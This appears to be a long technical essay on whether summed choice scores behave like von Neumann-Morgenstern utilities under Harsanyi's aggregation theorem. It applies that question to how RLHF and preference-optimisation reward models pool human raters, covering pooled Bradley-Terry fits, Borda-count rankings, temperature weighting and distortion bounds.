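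Some critics object to treating the two coin tosses as equally good, because someone who values equality may prefer the toss that gives both women the same outcome. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, acknowledges that people who think equality of well-being matters in itself have a principled reason to reject the ex ante Pareto principle. In 1967 Peter Diamond questioned the premise about society's preferences instead. If giving B to Ana is as good as giving it to Cleo, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ana, although the toss seems fairer. But these objections also apply to sums of true vNM utilities, so we can accept the premises for now and ask whether choice scores fit them.

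### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises don't determine a and c. A society that gives Ana a weight of 1 and Cleo a weight of 1,000 satisfies all of them, as does a society with the weights reversed.

The weights also have no meaning until someone chooses a unit for each person's utilities. If we double Cleo's utilities and halve her weight, society's ranking stays the same. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, notes that normalising individual utilities in different ways leaves the set of possible weighted sums unchanged. So "equal weights" is a definite policy only after we have fixed everyone's scale, for example to run from 0 to 1.

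Applied economists often use the unweighted average of people's vNM utilities as the planner's utility. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that this is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem but doesn't follow from it, because the theorem doesn't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities already has a meaning.

Sometimes the weights aren't unique. If Ana and Cleo must share a single outcome, they have the same preferences about it, so weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 2 and 0.

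Peitler and Schlag add premises that settle the weights. One is anonymity, which requires the planner's ranking to stay the same if people exchange preferences. Others limit how far the ranking can depend on which options are available and on preferences about unavailable ones. From these premises, Peitler and Schlag show that if each option on a menu is best for one person and worst for everyone else, the planner must be indifferent between all the options. This is possible only if a step from worst to best counts equally for everyone. The planner therefore adds utilities scaled from 0 for each person's worst option to 1 for their best, either on the menu or among all possible options, depending on the exact premises. So even with true vNM utilities, settling on a particular set of weights requires further ethical premises.

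### Scores with the wrong shape

Suppose a planner must choose one outcome for two people who both have Ben's scores and utilities. The planner adds their choice scores and treats the total as society's vNM utility. The options are M for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of W. Both people prefer M, as Ben did when he faced the same choice alone. But the lottery's expected total score is 2.4, compared with 2 for M, so the planner chooses the lottery.

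This violates the ex ante Pareto principle. Changing the weights cannot fix it, because any positive weights on two identical sets of scores favour the lottery. Adding more people like Ben doesn't help either.

Harsanyi's theorem shows when this kind of violation occurs. Let S be any weighted sum of choice scores. A planner who maximises the expected value of S satisfies the vNM axioms, with S as the utility function. If the planner also satisfies the Pareto principle, then by the theorem S must equal a weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities plus a constant, possibly with different weights from those on the scores. Conversely, any such sum with positive weights satisfies the Pareto principle.

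Two Bens fail this test. Their summed scores for W, M and B are 0, 2 and 4. To match the totals for W and B, we have to multiply Ben's utilities by 4, but then M gets 3.2 instead of 2.

However, the test applies to the total, so errors in two people's scores can cancel out. Dora has the same scores as Ben, but she enjoys risk, so her vNM utility for M is only 0.2. The table shows what happens when two people share an outcome.

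| People | Summed scores of W, M, B | Matching sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and another Ben | 0, 2, 4 | None |
| Ben and Dora | 0, 2, 4 | 2 × Ben's + 2 × Dora's |
| Ana and Ben | 0, 2, 4 | 4 × Ana's + 0 × Ben's |

For Ben and Dora, the planner gets an acceptable result only because Ben's caution happens to offset Dora's love of risk. For Ana and Ben, the planner gives equal weight to two identical sets of scores, but the total is Ana's vNM utility multiplied by four, so Ben has no influence on how the planner ranks gambles. If the options are M and a coin toss between W and B, Ana is indifferent and Ben prefers M. The planner is also indifferent, which violates the strong Pareto principle. The summed scores are the same in every row, so the planner cannot tell from them which of these situations applies.

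The errors no longer cancel if people can receive different outcomes. Suppose Dora always gets W while Ben gets W, M or B. Ben's scores then add 0, 1 or 2 to the total, but his utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1, and no multiple of them gives those numbers. When each person's outcome can vary while everyone else's stays fixed, every member's scores must equal a multiple of their utilities plus a constant.

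### Could the planner bend the total?

A defender of summed scores might say the planner's mistake was taking the expected value of the total score. The planner could instead use the total only to rank sure outcomes, then apply a curve to it before calculating expected values. This works for two Bens who share an outcome. If the planner applies Ben's own curve, φ, to their average score, the result is Ben's vNM utility, and the planner chooses M, as both Bens want.

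But suppose that the two Bens can receive different outcomes. By summed scores, the planner is indifferent between three arrangements:

- The first Ben gets B and the second gets W.
- The first Ben gets W and the second gets B.
- Both get M.

The two unequal arrangements and the one that gives both people M all have a total score of 2. A planner who satisfies the vNM axioms must therefore find a coin toss between the two unequal arrangements exactly as good as giving both people M. But the toss gives each person an even chance of B or W, which has an expected utility of 0.5, so both strictly prefer M, which has a utility of 0.8. This argument relies only on how the planner ranks sure outcomes, so no curve can avoid the conflict. The planner has to stop ranking sure outcomes by summed scores, violate the Pareto principle, or give up the vNM axioms.

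Fleurbaey and Mongin prove a general version of this result. They imagine a planner who ranks sure outcomes by adding up each outcome's values on a separate scale for each person, as early utilitarians did. Each scale ranks outcomes in the same order as the person's vNM utilities but may space them differently. If the planner can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the vNM axioms and the Pareto principle, each person's scale must be one of their vNM utility functions.

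The proof works by showing that the planner's curve is a straight line. Suppose one person's score rises by 1 while everyone else's stays the same. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility must rise by an amount that depends only on that person's change in outcome. The total before the change can be high or low, depending on everyone else's scores. A rise of 1 in the total must therefore add the same amount of social utility wherever it starts, so the planner's curve is straight. It follows that the curve linking each person's scores to their vNM utilities is straight too.

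The theorem requires outcomes to vary continuously and people's situations to vary independently. Fleurbaey and Mongin think independent variation is realistic when people care only about their own consumption and can throw some of it away. If everyone shares the same public goods, people's preferences must differ enough, so no two people can have the same preferences. The two Bens who shared an outcome didn't meet this condition, which is why the planner could apply a nonlinear function to their total.

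Fleurbaey and Mongin offer the theorem in support of Harsanyi. They think a utilitarian should accept his premises, which imply that the utilities in the utilitarian sum are vNM utilities. For choice scores, the same theorem is a reason for caution. We cannot assume that the scores are vNM utilities just because we want to add them, since that depends on how people choose between lotteries.

### How large is the error?

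If the scores have nearly the right shape, the planner's violations of the Pareto principle will be small. Nascimento measures them by the largest amount by which the planner's utility for one lottery can exceed its utility for another when no member prefers the first. For a finite set of outcomes, half of this amount equals the distance between the planner's utility function and the closest weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities with nonnegative weights. The distance is the largest gap between the two functions at any outcome.

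When two people like Ben share an outcome, the worst case compares M with a lottery that gives an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of W. Both are indifferent, but the summed scores are 2 for M and 3.2 for the lottery. The excess is 1.2, so the distance should be half that, 0.6. The closest sum of vNM utilities gives W, M and B the values −0.6, 2.6 and 3.4, which each differ by 0.6 from the summed scores of 0, 2 and 4. The excess is 30% of the gap between W and B on the planner's scale. If both people's utility for M were 0.55 instead of 0.8, the excess would be only 0.2, or 5% of the gap.

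So a planner can stay close to Harsanyi's conclusion even if the scores don't perfectly match the shape of the members' vNM utilities. But calculating the excess requires those utilities, or at least limits on how far the scores can differ from them, so the planner still has to learn something about the members' choices between lotteries.

### Scores with the wrong unit

Now suppose that the linking assumption holds for everyone, so that each person's score for an outcome is u(x)/τ plus a constant. Adding the scores gives

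u₁(x)/τ₁ + u₂(x)/τ₂ + … + uₙ(x)/τₙ + a constant

This is a weighted sum of vNM utilities in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their temperature. All the weights are positive, so the planner satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, including the strong Pareto principle. The planner will never choose a lottery if everyone prefers another available one.

The weights matter when people disagree. Suppose a planner can carry out only one of two policies. Policy P raises Ana's chance of getting B instead of W by 40 percentage points, and policy Q raises Cleo's by 60. Neither policy affects the other woman. On scales that run from 0 to 1, Ana gains 0.4 from P and Cleo gains 0.6 from Q. Ana's temperature is 0.5 and Cleo's is 1.

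| Policy | Who gains | Gain in vNM utility | Weight (1/τ) | Gain in choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Ana | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Q | Cleo | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A planner who gives the two utility scales equal weight chooses Q, while one who adds choice scores chooses P. The second planner favours Ana whenever her gain is more than half of Cleo's. The Pareto principle doesn't help us choose between the planners, because Ana prefers P and Cleo prefers Q.

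Peitler and Schlag's anonymity premise does rule out the second planner. Suppose the two women exchange preferences but keep their temperatures, so that Ana gains 0.6 from Q and Cleo gains 0.4 from P. Their score gains are then 1.2 and 0.4, and the planner switches from P to Q, even though only who holds each preference has changed. A defender could object that anonymity should require the women to exchange temperatures as well. But this assumes that a person's temperature is a good reason to give their preferences more or less weight, which is the point in dispute.

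### Are these weights as good as any others?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so its premises allow weights of 1/τ, just as they allow weighting people by height. A planner who cites the theorem has a reason to use some weighted sum of vNM utilities, but still needs a separate reason to weight by 1/τ.

There are also specific reasons to doubt 1/τ as a weight. If Cleo's temperature fell from 1 to 0.5 after a good night's sleep, her weight would double, even though she would want the same things as before. As a person's temperature approaches zero, their weight grows without limit, so someone whose choices almost never vary could outweigh everyone else combined. Some theorists argue that how finely a person discriminates between options gives a suitable common unit of welfare, but their arguments need premises that Harsanyi didn't use.

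The weights seem more reasonable if Cleo's scores are smaller because she has less at stake. In that case, moving from W to B is worth half as much to her as to Ana. Setting both scales to run from 0 to 1 would exaggerate her gains, and adding the choice scores would avoid this. But the planner cannot tell from her choices which explanation is right, even if those choices include gambles, and so has to find out how much she has at stake in some other way.

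Economists use a similar sum when they measure consumer surplus. They express each person's gain as the amount of money that would be worth as much to that person, which amounts to dividing the person's utility by the value they place on an extra unit of money. Peitler and Schlag show that the ranking of policies can depend on which good is used as the unit. Suppose one person values a unit of bread as much as three units of money, and another values a unit of money as much as two units of bread. Giving the first person one unit of bread produces a gain of 3 in money, and giving the second person two units of money produces a gain of 2. Measured in bread, the gains are 1 and 4, so the ranking reverses. Dividing by temperature is also a choice of unit that affects whose gains count for more.

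A planner could also try to do without a common scale of utility by averaging people's choices instead of their utilities, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* does. But noise still influences the result. If Ana picks x over y 88% of the time, and Cleo picks y over x 73% of the time, x wins 57% of their choices on average. Cleo has less influence on this average because her choices are closer to even.

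### Adding scores without the theorem

A planner might reply that adding choice scores does not depend on Harsanyi's theorem. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Francis Edgeworth wanted to add up people's welfare without considering lotteries. If choice scores measured strength of preference in the same unit for everyone, we could add them for the same reason. Fleurbaey and Mongin also mention a 1999 paper by C. M. Harvey, who based a version of the aggregation theorem on strengths of preference instead of vNM theory.

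This is a consistent position, but it needs a separate argument for adding the scores, because the Pareto principle allows many other formulas when only sure outcomes matter. Suppose two people can each have a score of 1, or one can have 2 while the other has 0. Adding the scores gives a tie. Adding their square roots favours the equal outcome, by 2 to 1.4, and adding their squares favours the unequal one, by 4 to 2. All three formulas respect unanimous preferences among sure outcomes.

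Harsanyi began his article with this problem. He recounts that economists had given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of intuitively measurable utilities because it could not withstand criticism from Vilfredo Pareto's followers. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a function of any form, which each person could choose according to their own ethical judgements. Harsanyi used lotteries to narrow these functions down to weighted sums. A planner who leaves lotteries out must find another way to narrow them down.

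An argument like Harvey's might provide one, but to apply it to choice scores, the planner would have to show that the scores measure strength of preference and explain why a unit of one person's score should count as much as a unit of another's.

The planner also has to rank lotteries when deciding under uncertainty. With two Bens, a planner who ranks sure outcomes by summed scores must violate one of Harsanyi's premises. The planner could defend this by saying that M is halfway between W and B in strength of preference, and that society shouldn't copy Ben's excessive caution. That may be a reasonable view about risk, but it means overruling a unanimous preference, so the planner cannot also cite Harsanyi's theorem in support of the sum.

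### Do vNM utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that even a sum of true vNM utilities is a sum of welfare. Eve and Finn, for example, have the same vNM utilities for money, although only Eve values each extra franc less than the last. A planner who applies Harsanyi's theorem would add utilities that are the same for both people, and Sen objected that nothing in the theorem connects these utilities with how well each person's life is going. Weymark added that the sum depends on an optional way of representing preferences. If we replaced each vNM utility with its square, the same social ranking would correspond to a sum of square roots. John Broome responded by doubting that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is for someone than another, as opposed to which is better. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark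 (2005) accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think their proposal rescues Harsanyi's interpretation. Greaves argues that before the 1940s the word "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale, much as "twice as big" could refer to a box's width or its volume. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to make the word precise by tying it to vNM utility, and could then prove that overall good is a weighted sum of well-being. Greaves agrees with Harsanyi's critics that this doesn't establish equal weights.

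Harsanyi's definition of well-being in terms of vNM utilities is useful because his theorem then shows that well-being adds up across people. Defining well-being by choice scores wouldn't give those scores the same support, even if the definition fitted the ordinary meaning of the word. The theorem would show this only if the scores had the same shape as vNM utilities, and it still wouldn't justify weighting people by 1/τ.

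## How reward models combine raters

A developer who trains a chatbot on people's comparisons is in much the same position as the planner who adds up choice scores. The developer treats the scores as vNM utilities both when ranking chatbots by the average score of their random answers and when giving each answer a single score on behalf of everyone who supplied comparisons. But developers usually fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices at once, rather than fitting each person's scores separately and adding them up. This gives people different influence than a sum would.

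### A chatbot's answers as a lottery

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a user who sends a prompt gets one of those answers at random. For the user, the model is a lottery over answers. Developers start with a reference model, train a reward model r on people's comparisons, and then look for the answer probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

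The first sum is the expected reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still starts from this objective.

If two models have drifted equally far, the developer chooses the one with the higher mean score. Suppose W, M and B are three answers to a prompt, and every user has Ben's scores and utilities. The reference model answers M half the time, B 30% of the time and W 20% of the time. One new model always answers M, and another answers B 60% of the time and W 40% of the time. Both have a drift of log 2, so the developer chooses the second, whose mean score is 1.2, compared with 1 for the first. But every user would prefer the first, just as Ben preferred M for certain to the same gamble.

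A defender could reply that people ask chatbots thousands of questions, so good and bad luck even out. That is reasonable when a good answer can make up for a bad one, as with dinner suggestions, but less so for drug doses.

The objective has a simple solution. The best new probability for each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

so the spacing of the scores determines how often the model gives each answer. If the reference model gives W, M and B equally often and λ is 1, Ben's scores of 0, 1 and 2 produce a model that answers M 24% of the time and B 67% of the time. With his vNM utilities on the same range (0, 1.6 and 2), the model would answer M 37% of the time and B 55% of the time. The unit of the scores matters less here. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, which the developer chooses anyway.

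The drift penalty also means that the whole objective isn't an expected utility, because the quantity being averaged depends on the new model's probabilities. As a result, the developer will strictly prefer a coin toss between two different but equally good models to either model alone, which violates the independence axiom. Harsanyi's premise that society satisfies the vNM axioms can therefore describe only the reward term.

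### Other functions of the win rate

Developers could have used a different function of the same choice frequencies. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the objective by replacing the expected reward with the average of Ψ(P(y over y′)), where y is the model's answer, y′ is a competing answer from some fixed source, and Ψ is any function that never decreases as the probability rises.

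The usual objective is the special case in which Ψ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the logit of P(y over y′) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the competing answers y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which model is chosen. Direct preference optimisation has the same solution.

If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the developer maximises the model's average win rate. This goal is just as natural, but it implies a different attitude to risk. Suppose the competing answer is always W. Then W wins 50% of the time against a copy of itself, M wins 73% and B wins 88%, so M is 61% of the way from W to B. A gamble with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of W wins 72.8% of the time, slightly less often than M, so the developer now chooses M. If the competing answer is always B, W wins 12% of the time, M wins 27% and B wins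 50%. M is then 39% of the way from W to B, and the developer chooses the gamble again.

Some Ψ would even reproduce Ben's attitude to risk. With W as the competing answer, Ψ(q) = (16/15)(1 − 4^(−logit q)) gives W, M and B the values 0, 0.8 and 1. But Dora makes the same choices as Ben between sure answers and would need a different Ψ, so the developer can't determine from the comparisons which function to use.

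Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to the logit for another reason. It grows without limit as the win rate approaches 100%, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. If one answer always beats another in the data, the logit is infinite, and the best model never gives the losing answer, however large λ is. This can easily happen by chance, since an answer that people prefer 80% of the time will win three comparisons out of three about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore recommend using the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. They add that the problem is smaller in practice with separate reward models, because developers regularise them to keep the scores finite.

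*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two approximations in the standard method. The first is converting pairwise preferences into scores, and the second is assuming that a reward model will score unfamiliar answers correctly. Direct preference optimisation removes only the second.

### What the average is an average of

In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' framework, the win rate is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to the other. A 73% win rate may therefore reflect both lasting disagreement between people and individuals' wavering, and the usual methods don't separate the two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) observes that both reward-model training and direct preference optimisation often assume all annotators have the same preferences.

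Aouad and colleagues allow users to have different utilities and try to estimate the average. They justify the average by Harsanyi's theorem, though they concede that their utilities don't cover lotteries. Their statement of the theorem adds a condition that society treats users symmetrically, which is meant to give every user equal weight. But their model assumes that the noise in every user's choices is the same size, so their target is an average of choice scores, which can have both the shape mismatch and the unit mismatch.

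*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for averaging that doesn't depend on lotteries. It divides users into types, each with its own scores. Comparisons never determine the zero of a type's scale, so adding 10 to all of one type's scores shouldn't change the social ranking. Shirali et al. prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. Multiplying the scores, for example, doesn't meet it, and neither does maximising the score of the worst-off type.

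The proof assumes we know the size of the noise. If we don't know people's temperatures, the unit of each type's underlying values is as arbitrary as the zero, and we can apply the same test to it. Any weighted sum that gives two types positive weight can fail this test when the types disagree, because stretching one type's scale can reverse the ranking. So this argument supports adding the scores only after someone has justified the unit.

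### Fitting one model to everyone

Fitting one model to everyone's choices doesn't recover the average score either. Suppose a developer is considering replacing an answer to a prompt with a new one. The new answer's choice score is 1 higher than the old one's for 70% of users and 4 lower for the other 30%, so the average change is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. The first group picks the new answer 73% of the time, and the second picks it 2% of the time. Overall, the new answer wins 51.7% of comparisons, so the fitted model scores it slightly above the old one.

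This is a special case of an example from Aouad and colleagues, in which the loss can be arbitrarily large. If 30% of users lose 100 instead of 4, the average change is −29.3, but the new answer still wins 51.2% of comparisons.

They describe this as recovering the wrong social preference, which is correct if a score of −4 means that those users have four times as much at stake. But the 30% might instead choose more consistently. Suppose everyone has equal stakes: 70% of users, with a temperature of 1, gain 1 unit of vNM utility, and 30%, with a temperature of 0.25, lose 1. The choice probabilities are the same as before, but the average change in utility is now +0.4. The fitted model therefore ranks the answer with the higher average utility first, even though the average choice score favours the other answer.

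Aouad and colleagues also derive how the pooled fit weights users. They represent each user's tastes as a list of numbers β, one for each feature of an answer. The user's score for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its number in β. If the feature differences between the compared answers follow a bell curve, the fitted tastes point in the direction of a weighted average of the users' β's. Each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. A choice with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.105 at 88% and 0.018 at 98%, so more decisive users get less weight.

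This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Once a user picks an answer 98% of the time, liking it twice as much can add at most 2 percentage points to its win rate. The fit therefore gives less weight to stronger preferences, but under the bell-curve assumption of Aouad and colleagues, the weight multiplied by the preference strength levels off instead of falling to zero. Their conclusion that the fit ignores the most decisive users altogether in the limit is therefore too strong. In the two-group example, the 30% who lose from the new answer bring its win rate down from 73% to about 51%, however much they lose.

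The table shows how much one rater contributes when answers x and y are the only options, depending on how reliably he or she picks x.

| Rater picks x over y | Added to x's lead when scores are summed | Added to x's win rate above 50%, before averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.5 | 12 points |
| 73% | 1 | 23 points |
| 88% | 2 | 38 points |
| 98% | 4 | 48 points |
| 99.995% | 10 | 50 points |

Pooling raters' choices reduces the unit mismatch but doesn't remove it. Decisive raters have less influence than they would if we summed individual scores, but still more than hesitant ones. Suppose 100 decisive raters like Ana prefer B to W, and some hesitant raters like Cleo prefer W to B with equally large vNM utilities. It takes 200 Cleos to balance the Anas if we sum their scores, about 165 if we pool their choices, and 100 if we give everyone's utilities equal weight.

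### Win rates depend on the other answers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two answers, the pooled fit orders them by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against all the answers, named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. Maximum likelihood then chooses scores that make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores are in the same order as the actual win rates.

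This order matches the order of a single rater's scores if the rater fits the Bradley-Terry model, but for a population it can differ from the order of the average scores. The two are the same if each person's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. They can differ when a group feels strongly about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot stops mentioning it, even though the information matters a great deal to the few who need it.

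The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user score a first answer 6 and 3, and a second answer 1 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins their direct comparison. If we add a third answer that both types score at 2, the first answer's Borda count rises to 0.62 and the second's to only 0.55, so the fitted ranking reverses even though neither type has changed its scores for the first two answers.

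Noise in annotators' choices can also reverse the ranking. If both types score the third answer at 4 instead, the first answer wins 54% of its comparisons with the other two, and the second wins 51%. Doubling everyone's temperature, with their underlying values unchanged, lowers the first answer's figure to 52% and raises the second's to 53%. If annotators choose more noisily at the end of a long shift, a developer who collects comparisons then could train a different chatbot from one who collects them in the morning, even though the annotators want the same things.

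Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on comparisons in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then gave the trained models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, one trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. The disagreement here was between two standards rather than two groups of people, but a single score concealed it in the same way.

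### Recovering the average

No method can recover the average score from anonymous comparisons in every case. In the two-group example, the new answer wins 51.7% of comparisons and has an average score of −0.5. But a population in which everyone scores it at +0.07 produces the same win rate. If each person supplies one comparison, even unlimited data would be identical for both populations, so a method that estimates the average score correctly for one must get it wrong for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for people who never make mistakes. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noise.

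Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that tastes are symmetric around the average, so that for every group of users who depart from it in one direction, an equally large group departs by the same amount in the other. A majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average score. Their sign estimator finds the scores that correctly predict the most individual choices, without using the size of each majority. With enough data, it recovers the order of the average scores.

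The researchers tested the estimator by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulate 200 personas based on real survey answers. For each of 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini stated the probability that each persona would prefer one to the other. The researchers fitted scores to each persona's probabilities, averaged the scores to get the target, and tried to recover that target from single simulated choices. They measured error by the angle between the true and estimated directions of average taste, where 0° is perfect and 90° means the two are unrelated. The angle was 63° for the usual pooled fit and 41° for the sign estimator. The pooled fit disagreed with the target on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The personas' tastes were not symmetric, so the method can help even when its assumption fails.

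The sign estimator doesn't always help. The two-group example isn't symmetric, and there the sign estimator also ranks the new answer higher, because a majority of choices favours it. With only one pair of answers, the sign estimator and the pooled fit always rank them the same way.

The experiment also treats the average choice score as the truth. A persona whose stated probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% has larger scores, so it counts for more in this target. The sign estimator gets closer to the target, but that is not evidence that a persona with more extreme probabilities has more to gain.

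### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly an alignment method can serve users on average. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that all users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the same temperature. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

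If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (1/(2τ)) × (1 + e^(−1/τ)) / (1 − e^(−1/τ))

when there are many possible answers. Without a drift penalty, the pooled Bradley-Terry fit has a distortion of at most D². The table gives both numbers for several temperatures. The second column shows how often a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0.

| Temperature | Better answer chosen | Best guarantee for any method (D) | Upper limit for the pooled fit (D²) |
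|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as choices become less noisy. When choices are very noisy, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so an answer's win rate rises almost in proportion to its utility. Averaging people's choices then comes close to averaging their utilities. But when choices are nearly certain, a user who slightly prefers an answer and one who strongly prefers it both pick it almost every time, so the data no longer show how much the answer matters to each.

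In the population behind the lower bound, a small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The majority gives the special answer 0 and all the others the same tiny positive utility. At a temperature of 0.5, each member of the minority picks the special answer 88% of the time, which is 38 points above an even split. If the curve were a straight line with the slope it has at its centre, the figure would be 50 points. We can set the majority's tiny utility so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the special answer from the others, although its average utility is 50/38, or about 1.31, times theirs.

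Gölz and colleagues show that the drift penalty can make the pooled fit's distortion grow exponentially as the temperature falls. In their example, nearly everyone likes answer c best, a second and b least, while a tiny minority loves b. Most comparisons in the data are against c, and a and b lose nearly all of them. The minority's support gives b a slightly better record than a, so b gets a higher score. But the reference model almost never gives answer c, and the drift penalty keeps the new model from giving it much more often. The new model therefore gives answer b nearly every time, even though most people like it least.

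Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does better in the worst case. It searches for a model whose answers win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other model within the same drift limit. Even with this limit, its distortion never exceeds D, which is the best general guarantee any method can offer.

These bounds describe the worst case, and typical populations may do much better. They also assume that every user has the same temperature, so the losses come entirely from fitting one model to people who disagree. If Ana and Cleo had different temperatures, a method could also go wrong by treating more consistent choices as a sign of greater need, and the bounds don't cover that error.

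### When only the best answer matters

The strongest defence of choice scores is that developers often need only the top-ranked answer. Suppose a chatbot drafts ten answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. With a single rater, only the order of the scores matters. Ben's scores and his vNM utilities both rank B above M and M above W, so both select B whenever it is among the drafts. Any increasing transformation of the scores would select the same answer, so it doesn't matter that the scores don't measure Ben's attitude to risk.

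The same is true of training without a drift penalty, because the best model always gives the highest-scoring answer. Aouad and colleagues make this point about their own estimator, which in general recovers only the order of the average scores. They also acknowledge that with the penalty, two sets of scores with the same order can produce different models. In their linear model, however, the sign estimator recovers the average tastes up to a positive multiple, which a developer can offset by changing λ.

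Even when a model gives one fixed answer to each prompt, its developer may have to accept a worse answer to one prompt to get a better answer to another, like Whitfill and Slocum's two developers. The ranking of answers within each prompt doesn't show which of these trade-offs are worth making.

The defence also fails when the top answer depends on several people's scores. Suppose Ana scores W, M and B at 0, 1 and 2, while a second rater, Gus, scores them at 2, 1 and 0. Each answer has a total of 2. If Gus's temperature halves, his scores become 4, 2 and 0, and W comes first with a total of 4. If his temperature doubles, they become 1, 0.5 and 0, and B comes first with a total of 2. Fitting one model to their pooled choices gives the same winners. Neither rater's ranking has changed, but the chatbot gives the answer preferred by whichever of them chooses more consistently.

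## Discriminability as a common unit between people

Some economists hold that the smallest gain a person can notice is the right unit for comparing people, so someone who notices more steps between two outcomes has more at stake. They would defend a developer who lets Ana's preference decide a chatbot's answer because she wavers less than Gus, which otherwise seems like a mistake. If they are right, a planner can add up choice scores as they stand, without using Harsanyi's theorem or asking anyone about lotteries.

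### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure by its intensity and duration, with the smallest increase a person can perceive as the unit of each. To compare groups, he added the number of people as a third dimension. Anyone who experiences one unit of intensity for one unit of time counts for one. A pleasure three perceivable steps above zero for one person is therefore worth as much as a pleasure one step above zero for three people over the same time.

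Edgeworth called the equality of these steps "a first principle incapable of proof", but he gave a reason to accept it within one person's life. Suppose a woman prefers one barely perceivable increase in pleasure to another. She must find the first more pleasant. If she can perceive the difference, the first increase contains at least two perceivable steps, so it wasn't barely perceivable.

Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz derived a similar rule from axioms in *Social Welfare Functions Based on Individual Rankings* (1952). In their model, each person sorts the options into as many levels as they can tell apart. The social ranking must respect unanimous preferences, treat everyone symmetrically, and keep the order of two options if one person moves both up by the same number of levels. The only ranking that meets these conditions orders the options by the sum of their levels across people.

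### From a majority rule to a sum

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, used an axiom that he calls the Weak Majority Preference Criterion. It applies to two options, x and y, when none of the s people in a society prefers y to x. Social welfare is higher in x than in y if either of these conditions holds:

- s is even, and at least s/2 people prefer x to y.
- s is odd, at least (s − 1)/2 people prefer x to y, and at least one other person's utility is no lower in x than in y.

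People prefer an option only if they can perceive that it is better, so someone can be slightly worse off under option x than under option y without preferring y. Ng concludes that social welfare is the unweighted sum of individual utilities, with each person's utility measured in just perceivable increments.

He sketches the proof in a later essay, *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. One unit is the largest change that a person fails to notice. If half the population gains slightly more than one unit and the other half loses exactly one, welfare rises because only the gainers notice. Welfare falls if half gains exactly one unit and the other half loses slightly more, since only the losers notice. Ng assumes that welfare changes smoothly with people's utilities, so it must stay the same when half gains exactly one unit and the other half loses exactly one.

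The table shows two changes of this kind in a society of four people.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
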